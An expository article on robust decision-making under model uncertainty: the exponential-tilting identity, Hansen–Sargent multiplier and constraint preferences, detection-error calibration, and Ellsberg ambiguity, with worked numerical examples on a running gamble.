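Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. It starts from the tilted distribution P*(x) = Q(x) exp(−λU(x))/Z, where Z = E_Q[exp(−λU)]. Taking logarithms gives

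log [P*(x)/Q(x)] = −λU(x) − log Z.

For any P, KL(P‖P*) is the average under P of log(P/Q) − log(P*/Q). Therefore

KL(P‖P*) = KL(P‖Q) + λE_P[U] + log Z,

and dividing by λ and rearranging gives

E_P[U] + (1/λ) KL(P‖Q) = −(1/λ) log Z + (1/λ) KL(P‖P*).

The first term on the right does not depend on P. The second is never negative and is zero only when P = P*. So the minimum is −(1/λ) log Z, and P* is the only distribution that reaches it. This is the earlier free-energy identity with β = −λ. *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) uses the same argument for general probability distributions, with a maximum in place of the minimum.

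The first of the proof's two conditions is that P must be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that any event with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P. Any other P would incur an infinite penalty, so the agent prepares for errors in its model's probabilities but not for events that the model leaves out. Hansen and colleagues point out that in continuous-time models driven by Brownian noise, this condition lets the adversary change the drift of a process but not its volatility.

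Second, Z must be finite, which is automatic when utility has a lower limit. If Z is infinite, the value is minus infinity, as *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) confirms for this kind of agent. In the earlier example, losses are exponentially distributed with mean 2. Suppose the adversary raises the mean to M and keeps the exponential shape, which gives a KL divergence of M/2 − 1 − log(M/2) nats. At λ = 0.25 the penalty is 4 per nat, and the adversary does best with M = 4. Expected utility is then −4 and the penalty adds 1.23, which gives the −2.77 found before. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is only 2 per nat. Each extra unit of mean loss then adds less than one unit to the penalty, so the adversary gains by raising M without limit.

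In a borderline case, Z is finite but the average utility under P* is minus infinity. The formula still gives the right value, although the adversary can approach that value but never reach it. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), which applies the maximising version to the distribution of job opportunities, excludes this case by assumption.

### The gamble with an adversary

At λ = 0.5, one nat costs the adversary 2 units of utility. The table shows some of its options for the running gamble.

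| Probability of the bad outcome | Expected utility | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.02 | 6.02 |
| 0.943 | 0.57 | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The adversary minimizes the sum of expected utility and the penalty by setting the probability of the bad outcome to 0.943. The sum is then 4.49, the same value the exponential utility function gave. Removing the remaining 5.7% chance of the good outcome would lower expected utility by only 0.57 but raise the penalty by 0.69, so the sum would increase.

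The adversary's tilt multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by e⁵, or about 148, raising them from 1:9 to about 16:1. Hansen and Sargent quote a joking description of such tilts as a statistical Murphy's law: "The probability of anything happening is in inverse proportion to its desirability." The actual relationship is exponential, which is harsher than inverse proportion when the stakes are large.

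Most of the 4.49 comes from the penalty, which gives less weight to bad scenarios that lie far from the model. An agent that ranked the gamble by its worst-case expected utility of 0.57 would trade it for a sure 1, while the agent in the formula would want at least 4.49.

### Multiplier preferences

Hansen and Sargent turned the right side of the formula into a theory of choice. An agent with multiplier preferences ranks each action a by

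min over P of { E_P[U_a] + θ KL(P‖Q) }, with θ = 1/λ,

where U_a is the utility that the action gives in each event. The name comes from the resemblance between θ and a Lagrange multiplier on a hard limit on relative entropy.

Q is the approximating model, the only one the agent fully specifies. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, took the idea from control engineering, where engineers had found from the mid-1970s that policies designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should. Economists also doubted their own models but assumed that the people in them had no such doubts, and Hansen and Sargent wanted those people to share the economists' worries. The agent cannot list the ways Q might be wrong and can say only that the alternatives it fears most are statistically close to Q. Hansen and Sargent argue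 that there are too many of these alternatives for a Bayesian to put a proper prior on them.

An agent may start with several models and average them to get Q. Suppose it has two models of the gamble, with a 5% and a 15% chance of the bad outcome, and gives them equal weight. It could doubt both the models and the weights. Exponential utility is exactly equivalent to a single layer of doubt, but Hashidate proves that these two layers combine into one exponential certainty equivalent based on Q if and only if they have the same penalty coefficient. With a coefficient of 2 for each, the gamble is worth 4.49, as before. If the agent trusts the weights completely and doubts only the models, it is worth 4.73.

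### What is the adversary for?

The agent need not believe that anyone is working against it. For Hansen and colleagues, the "malevolent agent" is a way to make the decision-maker look for the weak points of each candidate decision. The search produces a guarantee. Write V for the value of an action. Since V is a minimum over all P, every P satisfies

E_P[U] ≥ V − θ KL(P‖Q).

If the true distribution is P, the action's expected utility is at least the right side. This bound falls by θ for each nat of KL divergence, whichever action is chosen, so the action with the highest V has the best guarantee of this form at every level of model error.

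QuantEcon notes that lowering θ has two opposite effects on the bound. It lowers V, which weakens the guarantee when the model is nearly right, but it also makes the guarantee fall more slowly as the error grows. The numbers for the running gamble are as follows.

| True probability of the bad outcome | Actual expected utility | Guarantee with θ = 10 | Guarantee with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 8.41 | 4.49 |
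| 0.2 | 8 | 7.97 | 4.40 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.31 | 3.47 |
| 0.943 | 0.57 | −11.16 | 0.57 |

The guarantee with θ = 2 is the better one only when the model error exceeds about 0.49 nats.

Choosing an action involves a similar trade-off. In their 2001 paper, Hansen and Sargent used a small model by the economist Laurence Ball to compute three interest-rate rules for a central bank that wants steady inflation and output. They computed one rule as if the model were correct, and the other two with θ = 25 and θ ≈ 12 to make them robust to model errors. The robust rules did worse than the ordinary rule when the model was correct, and better when the errors were large enough and of the kind the adversary would choose. This shows that the method protects against the errors it was designed for, but it is little evidence of how the robust rules perform under other kinds of error, where their only guarantee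 is the bound.

### Choosing the price

Hansen and Sargent think θ should reflect how confident the agent is in its model given the historical data, and they suggest checking how easily the agent could use those data to distinguish the worst-case model from the approximating one. By this standard, θ = 2 is far too low for an agent that has seen the gamble played a few times. The worst-case model is 1.96 nats from Q, so if it were correct, ten plays would on average shift the log odds by about 20 in its favour, and the agent would already know. With θ = 10, the expected shift is only 0.7, which the agent could easily miss.

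A worst-case model chosen using this check can be quite plausible. QuantEcon plots one for US consumption growth between 1948 and 2006. It lowers average growth from 0.50% to 0.34% a quarter, leaves volatility unchanged, and fits the data almost as well as the approximating model.

### The worst case depends on the action

P* depends on the utility of the action being evaluated, so each action has its own worst-case model. For example, suppose a second gamble pays 10 when the first pays 0, and nothing otherwise. The approximating model gives a 10% probability that the first gamble pays 0. With θ = 2, the agent evaluates the first gamble as if this probability were 94%, and the second as if it were 0.07%. For the sure 8, the probability stays at 10%, because the adversary gains nothing by changing it.

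These numbers can't all be the agent's belief about the same event, and no single belief explains the values of the two gambles, 4.49 and 0.21. An agent that maximised expected utility would have to give the event a probability of 55% to arrive at the first value and 2% to arrive at the second. A pessimist in the everyday sense, who believes that bad events are likely, would be eager to bet on them, whereas the agent with multiplier preferences dislikes both sides of the bet.

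### When one fixed model is enough

In multiplier preferences, the agent moves first and the adversary chooses a model in response. If the adversary instead had to commit to a model first, the agent could choose the action that maximises expected utility under that model. Moving second never hurts the agent, so the value is at least as high in this order as in the original.

With only the gamble and the sure 8 available, and θ = 2, the value depends slightly on who moves first. If the agent moves first, it takes the sure 8 and gets a value of 8. If the adversary moves first, it raises the probability of the bad outcome to 20%, where the gamble is also worth 8. It stops there because the agent would take the sure 8 if the gamble were worth any less. The penalty for this distortion is 0.09, so the value is 8.09. The sure 8 is also not the best response to its own worst-case model, Q, under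 which the gamble is worth 9.

The gap disappears if the agent can take a share of the gamble. With a share s, it gets 8 + 2s in the good event and 8 − 8s in the bad one. The best share is about 0.16, with a value of 8.09, and the worst-case model for that share gives the bad outcome a probability of exactly 20%. Under this model every share has the same expected utility, so 0.16 is a best response to it. (Tossing a biased coin to choose between the two options would also work, but only if the adversary could not tamper with the coin.)

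This is an instance of the minimax theorem. The order of play makes no difference if the agent can blend any two actions, expected utility is concave in the action, and some technical conditions on continuity and compactness hold. The theorem also requires the total to be convex in the adversary's choice of P, which it always is. Under these conditions, there are an action and a model that are each the best reply to the other. The robust action maximizes ordinary expected utility under this fixed model, although, as the gamble shows, other actions may do equally well.

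In problems with many steps, the exchange must hold at every step, which Hansen and colleagues call a Bellman–Isaacs condition. The adversary's distortion may also depend on the state of the system, which the agent's actions affect. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) handle this dependence for linear systems with quadratic payoffs by adding a copy of the state. The copy evolves as if the agent were following the robust rule, and the distortions depend only on the copy. The agent can't influence the copy, so it faces an ordinary planning problem, whose solution is the robust rule. The agent gets the same rule when it and the adversary choose simultaneously in each period.

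In these linear problems, the agent's caution affects its decisions only through its forecasts. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes a two-step calculation. The agent first works out what it would do if it knew the future values of everything outside its control, as an agent without doubts about its model would. It then fills in those values with forecasts from a model deliberately skewed toward outcomes that are worse for the agent.

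The fixed model also provides an answer to a possible complaint that robust choices are irrational. In Bayesian decision theory, a decision is undominated if some probability distribution makes it optimal, and QuantEcon reports that Hansen and Sargent used the worst-case model to show that robust decisions are undominated. But the agent can find this distribution only after solving the whole problem, and the distribution depends on the available actions. If the sure option falls from 8 to 7, the fixed model's probability of the bad outcome rises from 20% to 30%, whereas a Bayesian's belief about the gamble would stay the same because the agent has learned nothing new about it.

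## How does a fixed limit on model error differ from a price on it?

Under multiplier preferences, an imagined adversary may distort the agent's model as far as it likes but pays θ for every nat. The alternative is to give the adversary a budget of δ nats, which it can use for free and can't exceed. An agent with constraint preferences ranks each action by

min E_P[U] over all P with KL(P‖Q) ≤ δ,

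the worst expected utility inside a KL ball of radius δ. This is a special case of a theory by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions and judges each action by the least favourable one.

### From the budget to a price

Write V(θ) = −θ log E_Q[exp(−U/θ)] for the value of an action under multiplier preferences. The guarantee from the previous section says that E_P[U] ≥ V(θ) − θ KL(P‖Q) for every P. Inside the ball the relative entropy is at most δ, so the worst expected utility there is at least V(θ) − θδ. This holds for every θ, and the best of these lower bounds is

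max over θ ≥ 0 of { −θ log E_Q[exp(−U/θ)] − θδ }.

Maximizing V(θ) − θδ over θ is the dual of the original problem, and the two problems have the same value. The slope of V(θ) is KL(P*‖Q), where P* is the tilted distribution for that θ, so the maximum is where KL(P*‖Q) = δ. This P* lies on the surface of the ball and has expected utility V(θ) − θδ, so the adversary can reach the bound.

For the running gamble with δ = 0.1, the bound is 4.29 at θ = 2, 7.03 at θ = 5 and 6.74 at θ = 20. The best bound is 7.43, at θ ≈ 8.8. The worst-case model gives the bad outcome a probability of 25.7%.

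The dual replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) uses it to reweight samples from a Bayesian posterior. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies it to training language models on human feedback, where the tilt puts more weight on the stretches of text with the highest losses.

### The same worst case with a different value

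Each radius has a matching θ at which an adversary penalized for model error would choose the same worst-case model. The pairs for the running gamble are as follows.

| δ | Worst-case probability of the bad outcome | Value with budget δ | Matching θ | Value with price θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 8.55 | 23.7 | 8.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 7.43 | 8.8 | 8.31 |
| 0.511 | 0.5 | 5.00 | 4.6 | 7.32 |
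| 1.958 | 0.943 | 0.57 | 2 | 4.49 |
| 2.303 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 1.958, the worst-case model in the ball is the same as at λ = 0.5, but the gamble is worth 0.57 under the limit and 4.49 under the penalty. The difference of 3.92 is the penalty itself, θδ. Once δ reaches log 10, about 2.30, the ball contains the distribution in which the bad outcome is certain, so raising δ further changes nothing. With a penalty instead of a limit, no θ > 0 makes the adversary choose that distribution.

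The matching θ depends on the gamble as well as on δ. If the gamble pays 1 instead of 10, the worst-case probability for δ = 0.1 is still 25.7%, but the matching θ falls from 8.8 to 0.88. So two agents can agree on one choice and differ on the next. An agent with δ = 0.1 values the original gamble at 7.43, and an agent with θ = 5 values it at 7.53, so both prefer the sure 8. If all the payoffs are divided by ten, the first agent values the gamble at 0.74 and still takes the sure option, now worth 0.8, but the second values the gamble at 0.89 and takes it.

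*Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) proved that the two kinds of preference can still lead to the same decision in a given problem. For any radius, some price gives the same robust action and the same worst-case model. The converse needs the minimax condition from the previous section.

The match can be weak. When the agent could take a share of the gamble, the best share at θ = 2 was 0.16, and the worst-case probability of the bad outcome was 20%. That worst case is 0.044 nats from Q. An agent with δ = 0.044 faces the same 20% at every positive share, so it is indifferent between all shares, including 0.16. It takes the whole gamble if δ is slightly smaller and none of it if δ is slightly larger. Under a price, the best share rises smoothly, in proportion to θ, until it reaches 1 at θ ≈ 12.

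### Standard deviation instead of variance

When the distortion is small, V(θ) is roughly the mean minus Var/(2θ), where Var is the variance of U under Q. Putting this into the dual and maximising gives θ ≈ √(Var/(2δ)) and

value ≈ E_Q[U] − √(2δ Var_Q[U]).

For the gamble, this approximation gives 8.58 at δ = 0.01 and 7.66 at δ = 0.1, against true values of 8.55 and 7.43. At δ = 1.958 it gives 3.06, far above the true 0.57. The approximation is exact for a Gaussian, because the adversary's best move is to shift the mean and leave the variance unchanged. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) shows that this also holds for linear payoffs with many Gaussian inputs.

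A fixed limit therefore subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, while a fixed penalty on model error subtracts a multiple of the variance. Doubling the stakes doubles the first deduction and quadruples the second. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant multiplies the constraint value by the same constant, exactly and for any distribution, so the choice of δ doesn't depend on the unit of utility, unlike the choice of λ or θ.

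For small gambles the standard deviation matters much more than the variance. QuantEcon plots the agent's indifference curves for consumption in two equally likely states. Under constraint preferences the curve has a kink where consumption is the same in both states, because the worst-case probabilities jump as soon as consumption is higher in one of them. Because of this kink, an agent with δ above 0.044 refuses even a tiny share of the running gamble.

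The kink also changes the small-stakes problem that Rabin raised against concave utility. With δ = 0.0012, an agent whose utility is linear in money and whose other wealth is certain treats a fair coin as if the bad side had a probability of 52.4%. It rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $10,000 or gaining $20,000. However, it would also reject the first bet if the amounts were in cents or in millions of dollars, so its caution does not depend on whether it can afford the loss.

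### Rare disasters

The two agents respond differently to unlikely events. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and nothing else affects utility. With δ = 0.1, the adversary raises that probability to about 1.2%, whether the event reduces utility by 1 unit or by 100. With θ = 8.8, the increase depends on the size of the loss. The adversary raises the probability to about three in a million if the loss is 10 units, and to about 8% if it is 100.

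A KL limit of δ lets the adversary raise the probability of an event from a small q to at least δ/log(1/q), which falls very slowly as q shrinks. If the probability of a loss shrinks only as a power of its size, the adversary can make the expected loss arbitrarily large by shifting probability to larger and larger losses, so the worst expected utility is minus infinity. Hu and Hong prove that the worst expected utility is minus infinity for every positive δ unless the exponential average E_Q[exp(−U/θ)] is finite for some θ.

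When some θ gives a finite value, a fixed limit on model error is safer than a fixed θ. In the earlier example of exponentially distributed losses with mean 2, the multiplier value is minus infinity for any θ of 2 or less. With a limit, a radius of 0.1 raises the worst-case mean loss to about 3.0, and a radius of 1 raises it to 6.3. The value stays finite at every radius because the matching θ is always above 2.

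### How large should the budget be?

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, set the amount of caution by how hard it is to tell the worst-case model from the agent's own. They imagine someone who thinks the two models equally likely, sees N observations and picks the model under which the data are more probable. The detection error probability is the chance of picking wrongly, averaged over the cases where each model is true. It is 50% when the data don't help tell the models apart and approaches zero as observations accumulate. An agent should worry about models for which this probability is still fairly high, given the data it has.

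For the gamble with δ = 0.1, the bad outcome has a probability of 10% under the first model and 25.7% under the second. After 10 plays, the best rule is to choose the second model if the bad outcome has occurred at least twice. This rule is wrong 26% of the time if the first model is true and 23% if the second is, so the detection error probability is about 25%. It falls to 9% after 40 plays and 2% after 100. A δ of 0.1 is therefore reasonable for an agent that has seen 10 plays but not for one that has seen 100.

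Exact error probabilities are hard to compute in complicated models, so Anderson and colleagues also use an upper bound due to Herman Chernoff. For independent observations, one version of it is

½ (Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))^N.

For the gamble it gives 21% after 40 plays, more than twice the true figure, so it is a loose guide.

If the two models are Gaussians that differ only in their means, the error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −√(Nδ/2), where N is the number of observations and δ is the relative entropy per observation. Holding the error at 10% requires Nδ to be about 3.3, so the radius should shrink in inverse proportion to N.

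Anderson and colleagues applied the method to the stock market, where the reward for bearing risk seems too large for ordinary risk aversion to explain. This reward, measured as extra average return per unit of standard deviation, is about 0.25 in quarterly data. In their simplest model, investors' fear of a worse average growth rate contributes 0.1 if the model they fear has a detection error probability of 24% after 200 quarters. It contributes 0.2 if that probability is 8%, and 0.4 if it is 0.2%. They conclude that plausible doubts about the model can account for a substantial part of the reward, but not all.

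The same paper shows why a price chosen for one problem may not suit another. With θ held fixed, the worst-case model was easier to detect in an economy with persistent swings in growth than in one without them. If θ expresses a taste for risk, it should be the same in both economies, but if it expresses doubt about the model, it should be adjusted until the worst cases are equally hard to detect. For this reason, Hansen and Sargent say in their lecture slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) that they really care about the constraint problem, and they treat the multiplier problem as a convenient way to solve it. They fix θ, solve for the worst-case model, compute its relative entropy, and try another θ if the result is not the intended radius.

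The detection test measures how long it would take to detect an error from the data, not how likely the error is. Anderson and colleagues also assume that their agent never uses new data to improve its model, arguing that learning would take too long to be worth much to an agent that discounts the future. The test can guide the choice of δ only where there are relevant data. Hu and Hong list the lack of practical guidelines for choosing the radius, at least for continuous distributions, among the main limitations of their method.

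### Does the budget carry over to later decisions?

When an agent makes several decisions in sequence, a single limit on relative entropy can cover all of them. The total relative entropy is that of the first step plus the average, under P, of the relative entropy of later steps. The adversary can then concentrate the model error where it does the most damage.

Suppose an agent with a budget of δ = 0.1 nats must first play a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, then choose between the running gamble and a sure 8. When the agent plans at the start, it assumes the adversary will use almost the whole budget on the first gamble, because the stakes are ten times larger. That leaves about 0.0006 nats for the running gamble, which is then worth 8.89, so the agent plans to choose it over the sure 8.

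Now suppose that the first gamble has paid nothing, and the agent reconsiders using every model that was in the original ball. One of these models gave the first gamble only a 1% chance of paying nothing. This uses 0.071 nats and leaves 0.029. But later distortions count only in proportion to the probability of reaching them, so 0.029 nats in total allows 2.9 nats after this event. That is enough to make the bad outcome of the second gamble certain. The agent now values the second gamble at 0 and abandons its plan. (If the first gamble had paid 100, the agent would value the second at about 7.3 and abandon the plan as well.)

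Zengjing Chen, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider criticised constraint preferences for this kind of inconsistency. Hansen and Sargent replied in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001) that the inconsistency arises only if the adversary may go back and change the probabilities of events that have already happened, which they saw no reason to allow. Instead, the agent should carry the unused budget forward as a state variable, part of the description of its situation, like its wealth. In the example, it arrives at the second choice with 0.0006 nats left, values the gamble at 8.89 and follows its plan. This extra variable lets the agent solve the problem one step at a time by ordinary dynamic programming.

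The reply has a drawback, which Hansen and Sargent acknowledge. The remaining budget depends on how the adversary would have divided the whole budget, and therefore on outcomes that never occurred. The agent must also commit to that division. In the example, the agent almost stops doubting its model of the second gamble because an earlier, unrelated gamble was larger, which is hard to defend as a description of what the agent knows.

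Chen and Epstein preferred to fix a separate limit for each period in advance. This removes the inconsistency, because the adversary can't move its budget between periods. Hansen and Sargent objected that such limits also require an unexplained commitment. They added that many realistic errors require limits that vary with the state of the system, and that the researcher would have to specify these by hand.

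Multiplier preferences avoid the dispute because they penalize the adversary's distortions at a constant rate, so there is no fixed allowance to use up. The problem returns in another form when the agent can't observe the full state. Hansen, Mayer and Sargent (2010), in *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems*, compared four versions of the game against the adversary. In three of them, the worst-case beliefs about the hidden state were inconsistent over time, while the fourth was designed to keep them consistent.

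### Reversing or replacing the divergence

The ball has a different shape if it limits KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that P must then allow every outcome Q allows, but may also allow outcomes Q rules out. For the gamble with a radius of 0.1, the worst-case probability of the bad outcome is 28%, close to the earlier 26%. This probability never reaches 1, however large the radius.

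The reversed ball matters more when the model Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible. Suppose such an outcome has utility −100. An ordinary KL ball of any radius keeps its probability at zero. The reversed ball with radius 0.1 lets the adversary give it a probability of at least 9.5%, which lowers the value of the gamble to −1.4 or less. The designer still has to list the outcome and give it a utility.

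Reversing the divergence breaks the link with exponential utility. The worst-case distribution becomes P(x) = θQ(x)/(U(x) + c), with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Apart from the constant, this is the Murphy's law that Hansen and Sargent quoted, with probability in inverse proportion to desirability. Kuhn and colleagues report that the reversed ball, with a radius that shrinks as 1/N, gives the least conservative confidence bound on an expected loss in large samples.

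Other divergences change what the adversary can do:

- **Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary takes 10% of the probability from the best outcomes and moves it to the worst one. The gamble is then worth 8, or −2 if the outcome with utility −100 is possible.
- **The χ² divergence** is the average under Q of (P/Q − 1)². With radius r, the value is the mean minus √(r Var), provided that no probability would become negative. This turns the approximation for small KL balls into an exact formula, and it needs only a finite variance, so it can cope with some losses that make the KL value minus infinity.
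- **Wasserstein distance** measures how much probability moves and how far. KL divergence treats a change from 10 to 9.99 like any other change of outcome, while Wasserstein distance treats it as tiny. For a convex loss with a bounded slope, defined for all real inputs, the worst expected loss is the original average plus the radius times the steepest slope.

*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) limits a weighted sum of a transport cost and the KL divergence, so both the distance and the change in probability count toward the adversary's limit. Such choices lose some of KL's convenience. For a general divergence, *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* has to adjust every sample's weight step by step and project the result back into the ball, whereas KL requires only a search for one θ.

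## Is this aversion to risk or to ambiguity?

An agent with exponential utility and an agent that fears its model is wrong value each gamble identically, so an observer can't tell which kind of agent is choosing when the gambles all depend on a single source of uncertainty. QuantEcon nevertheless lists the two separately, as risk-sensitive and multiplier preferences. An observer can tell them apart only with a second source of uncertainty, one whose probabilities the agent knows.

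### Ellsberg's two boxes

Daniel Ellsberg published the classic test in 1961. Box A holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones. Box B also holds 100 balls, but the player doesn't know how many are black. The player picks a box and wins a prize if a ball drawn from it is black. Most people pick box A, usually around 70% according to Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2016) in *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing*. If the experimenter changes the winning color to white before anyone draws a ball, without changing the boxes, most people still pick box A. Ortega and colleagues point out that Leonard Savage, who formulated the theory of subjective expected utility, violated it in this way himself.

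No agent with exponential utility and a single prior can strictly prefer box A both times. Let m be the agent's overall probability of drawing black from box B, averaged over everything the box might contain. If the prize has utility 10, a bet on black from box B is worth

−(1/λ) log [1 − m + m exp(−10λ)],

which rises with m. Preferring box A when black wins therefore requires m < 0.5, and preferring it when white wins requires m > 0.5. The value of λ makes no difference, because when a bet can only be won or lost, every expected-utility agent wants the higher chance of winning.

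A robust agent fails in the same way if its adversary is penalised at the same rate for distorting any probability, because its values come from the same formula. With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, both boxes are worth 1.37 whichever colour wins. This agent is pessimistic about every bet, but Ellsberg's choices require it to be more pessimistic about box B than about box A.

### Tilting only the composition

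Ortega and colleagues get this extra pessimism by giving a negative inverse temperature to the composition of box B and to nothing else. The agent starts with equal probabilities for the 101 possible compositions. If a fraction h of the balls would win, the bet has an expected utility of 10h, and the agent accepts this average without any further adjustment for risk. The value of the bet is then

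−(1/λ) log E_Q[exp(−10λh)],

where the expectation is over compositions. At λ = 0.5 this gives 3.20 for a bet on black and, by symmetry, 3.20 for a bet on white. Box A is worth 5 in both cases, so the agent picks it both times. It evaluates the bet on black as if box B held about 19 black balls on average, and the bet on white as if it held about 19 white ones.

In the decision tree that Ortega and colleagues draw for this problem, the box's composition comes before the bet. If applied literally, their method for solving such trees would let the agent see the composition before betting. Grau-Moya and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate value for each option, as in the formula above.

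The two attitudes also respond differently to learning. In *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty*, Grau Moya (2016) explains that ambiguity disappears as the agent's beliefs about the unknown parameter become concentrated, while risk remains. Suppose the agent watches ten draws with replacement from box B, and five are black. The bet's value rises from 3.20 to about 4.53. After 100 draws with 50 black, it is about 4.94. An agent that also tilts the draw itself would value the bet at 1.37 in all three cases, because its overall probability of winning is always one half.

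### What the axioms require

Decision theorists look for patterns of choice that force an agent's preferences into a particular formula. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini did this in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences* (2006) for a broad family that they called variational preferences. These agents rank acts by

min over P of { E_P[U] + c(P) }.

An act specifies an outcome for every state of the world, and c(P) is the adversary's penalty for choosing P. The penalty can be any convex function that has a minimum of zero and meets a technical continuity condition. Setting c(P) = θ KL(P‖Q) gives multiplier preferences. A penalty of zero inside a KL ball and infinity outside it gives constraint preferences.

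Most of the axioms are standard requirements, such as a complete and consistent ranking, but two are more distinctive. Under uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two acts must like a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. For example, a player could toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or white from box B. This wins half the time whatever the box contains, so it is worth 5, while each bet alone is worth 3.20. The second axiom, weak certainty independence, applies when the agent mixes each of two acts with the same sure outcome in the same proportions. If it prefers one mixture to the other, it must keep that preference when a different sure outcome replaces the first in both mixtures and the proportions stay the same.

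Strzalecki showed in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) that, technical conditions aside, one further axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle, singles out relative entropy as the penalty. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, their ranking can't depend on what that outcome is. Multiplier preferences satisfy it because E_Q[exp(−λU)] is a sum over states, so the terms for the shared outcomes cancel when the agent compares the acts. Under constraint preferences, changing a shared outcome can alter the worst-case probabilities of the other states and reverse the ranking.

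Another of Ellsberg's experiments also challenges the sure-thing principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a win on yellow added to each bet, so the principle rules out this reversal. Multiplier preferences over the colour of the ball satisfy the principle, so they rule it out too. They can accommodate Ellsberg's choices only if the agent treats some of the uncertainty differently from the rest.

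Strzalecki's framework allows for this by including objective lotteries, such as fair coin tosses, which the agent evaluates by ordinary expected utility. Consider two agents offered a $10 prize if it rains tomorrow. Both agents' models give rain a 50% chance. The first agent has utility linear in money and multiplier preferences with θ = 2. The second has exponential utility with λ = 0.5 per dollar and no doubt about its model. Both value the bet at $1.37, and they would agree about every other bet on the weather. If the prize depends on a fair coin toss instead, the first agent values the bet at $5 and the second still values it at $1.37.

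An observer can infer the curvature of the agent's utility from its choices about the coin. Its choices about the weather depend on both that curvature and θ, so the observer can then work out θ in the agent's own units of utility. This works only if the agent trusts its probabilities for the coin.

### Doubt about the prior and doubt about the models

Box B has two layers of uncertainty, the composition and the draw. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, separate the same two layers in general. They consider an agent with a prior over several models, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. An adversary can distort the prior or the models, and the total relative entropy is the sum of two parts:

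total = KL(distorted prior‖prior) + average KL(distorted model‖model),

where the average uses the distorted prior.

The gamble's value depends heavily on what the adversary can distort. In the earlier version of the running gamble, two equally weighted models give the bad outcome a 5% and a 15% chance. With θ = 2, if the adversary can distort everything, the gamble is worth 4.49, as before, and only 0.11 of the 1.96 nats of distortion come from changing the prior weights on the models. If it can change only those weights, it can only shift weight from one model to the other, and the gamble is worth 8.94.

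This second calculation has the same form as the tilt on the composition of box B. Hansen and Miao note that it is also a special case of the "smooth ambiguity" model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, in which the agent dislikes variation in expected utility from one possible model to another, and no adversary is needed. So the same two readings apply to aversion to ambiguity, which can be either a taste or a fear that the prior is wrong, and the formula is the same for both.

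The two kinds of doubt also affect decisions differently as decisions become more frequent. Suppose an investment's yearly return has a variance of 4 from random noise and 1 from uncertainty about its average growth rate. Over a month, the noise contributes a variance of 4/12, or 0.33, but the unknown growth rate contributes only 1/144, or 0.007, because its effect on the return is proportional to time and its variance is therefore proportional to time squared. The ratio rises from 4:1 to 48:1. With a fixed θ, doubt about the prior therefore has almost no effect on decisions over very short intervals, while aversion to the noise matters as much as it does over longer ones.

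Hansen and Miao restore the effect by making the θ for the prior shrink in proportion to the interval. They at first call this ad hoc, but then support it with a model of repeated decisions. They find no such problem with ordinary risk aversion. In their example, a constant coefficient gives the same value however finely the agent divides the year. A designer could therefore use the same risk coefficient for an agent that acts monthly and one that acts hourly, but would have to change the ambiguity coefficient.

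More recent axiomatic work separates ambiguity about which model is right from misspecification, the possibility that none is. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, first circulated in 2020, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci start from a set of models that the agent takes seriously. The adversary may choose a distribution outside the set, with a penalty of θ per nat of relative entropy from the nearest model in it. The resulting value is the lowest multiplier value across the models in the set. In the limit as θ goes to infinity, the agent trusts that one of its models is right and uses the worst of them, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

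Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) keeps a prior over the models. The agent computes a multiplier value under each model and averages these values. The agent's λ falls when the models explain past observations well. The next table applies all these rules to the two-model gamble, with θ = 2 in the rules that use it.

| Rule | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| Trust the models and the weights | 9 |
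| Doubt only the weights | 8.94 |
| Trust the models and use the worse one (Gilboa and Schmeidler) | 8.5 |
| Doubt each model and average the values (Lanzani) | 4.73 |
| Doubt the models and the weights together | 4.49 |
| Doubt each model and use the worst value (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues) | 3.72 |

Doubt about the models matters far more than doubt about the weights in this gamble, because the two models are so similar. If they were further apart, doubt about the weights would matter more. With box B, where the models range from no winning balls to 100, the worst model alone gives a value of zero.

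### Experiments on human movement

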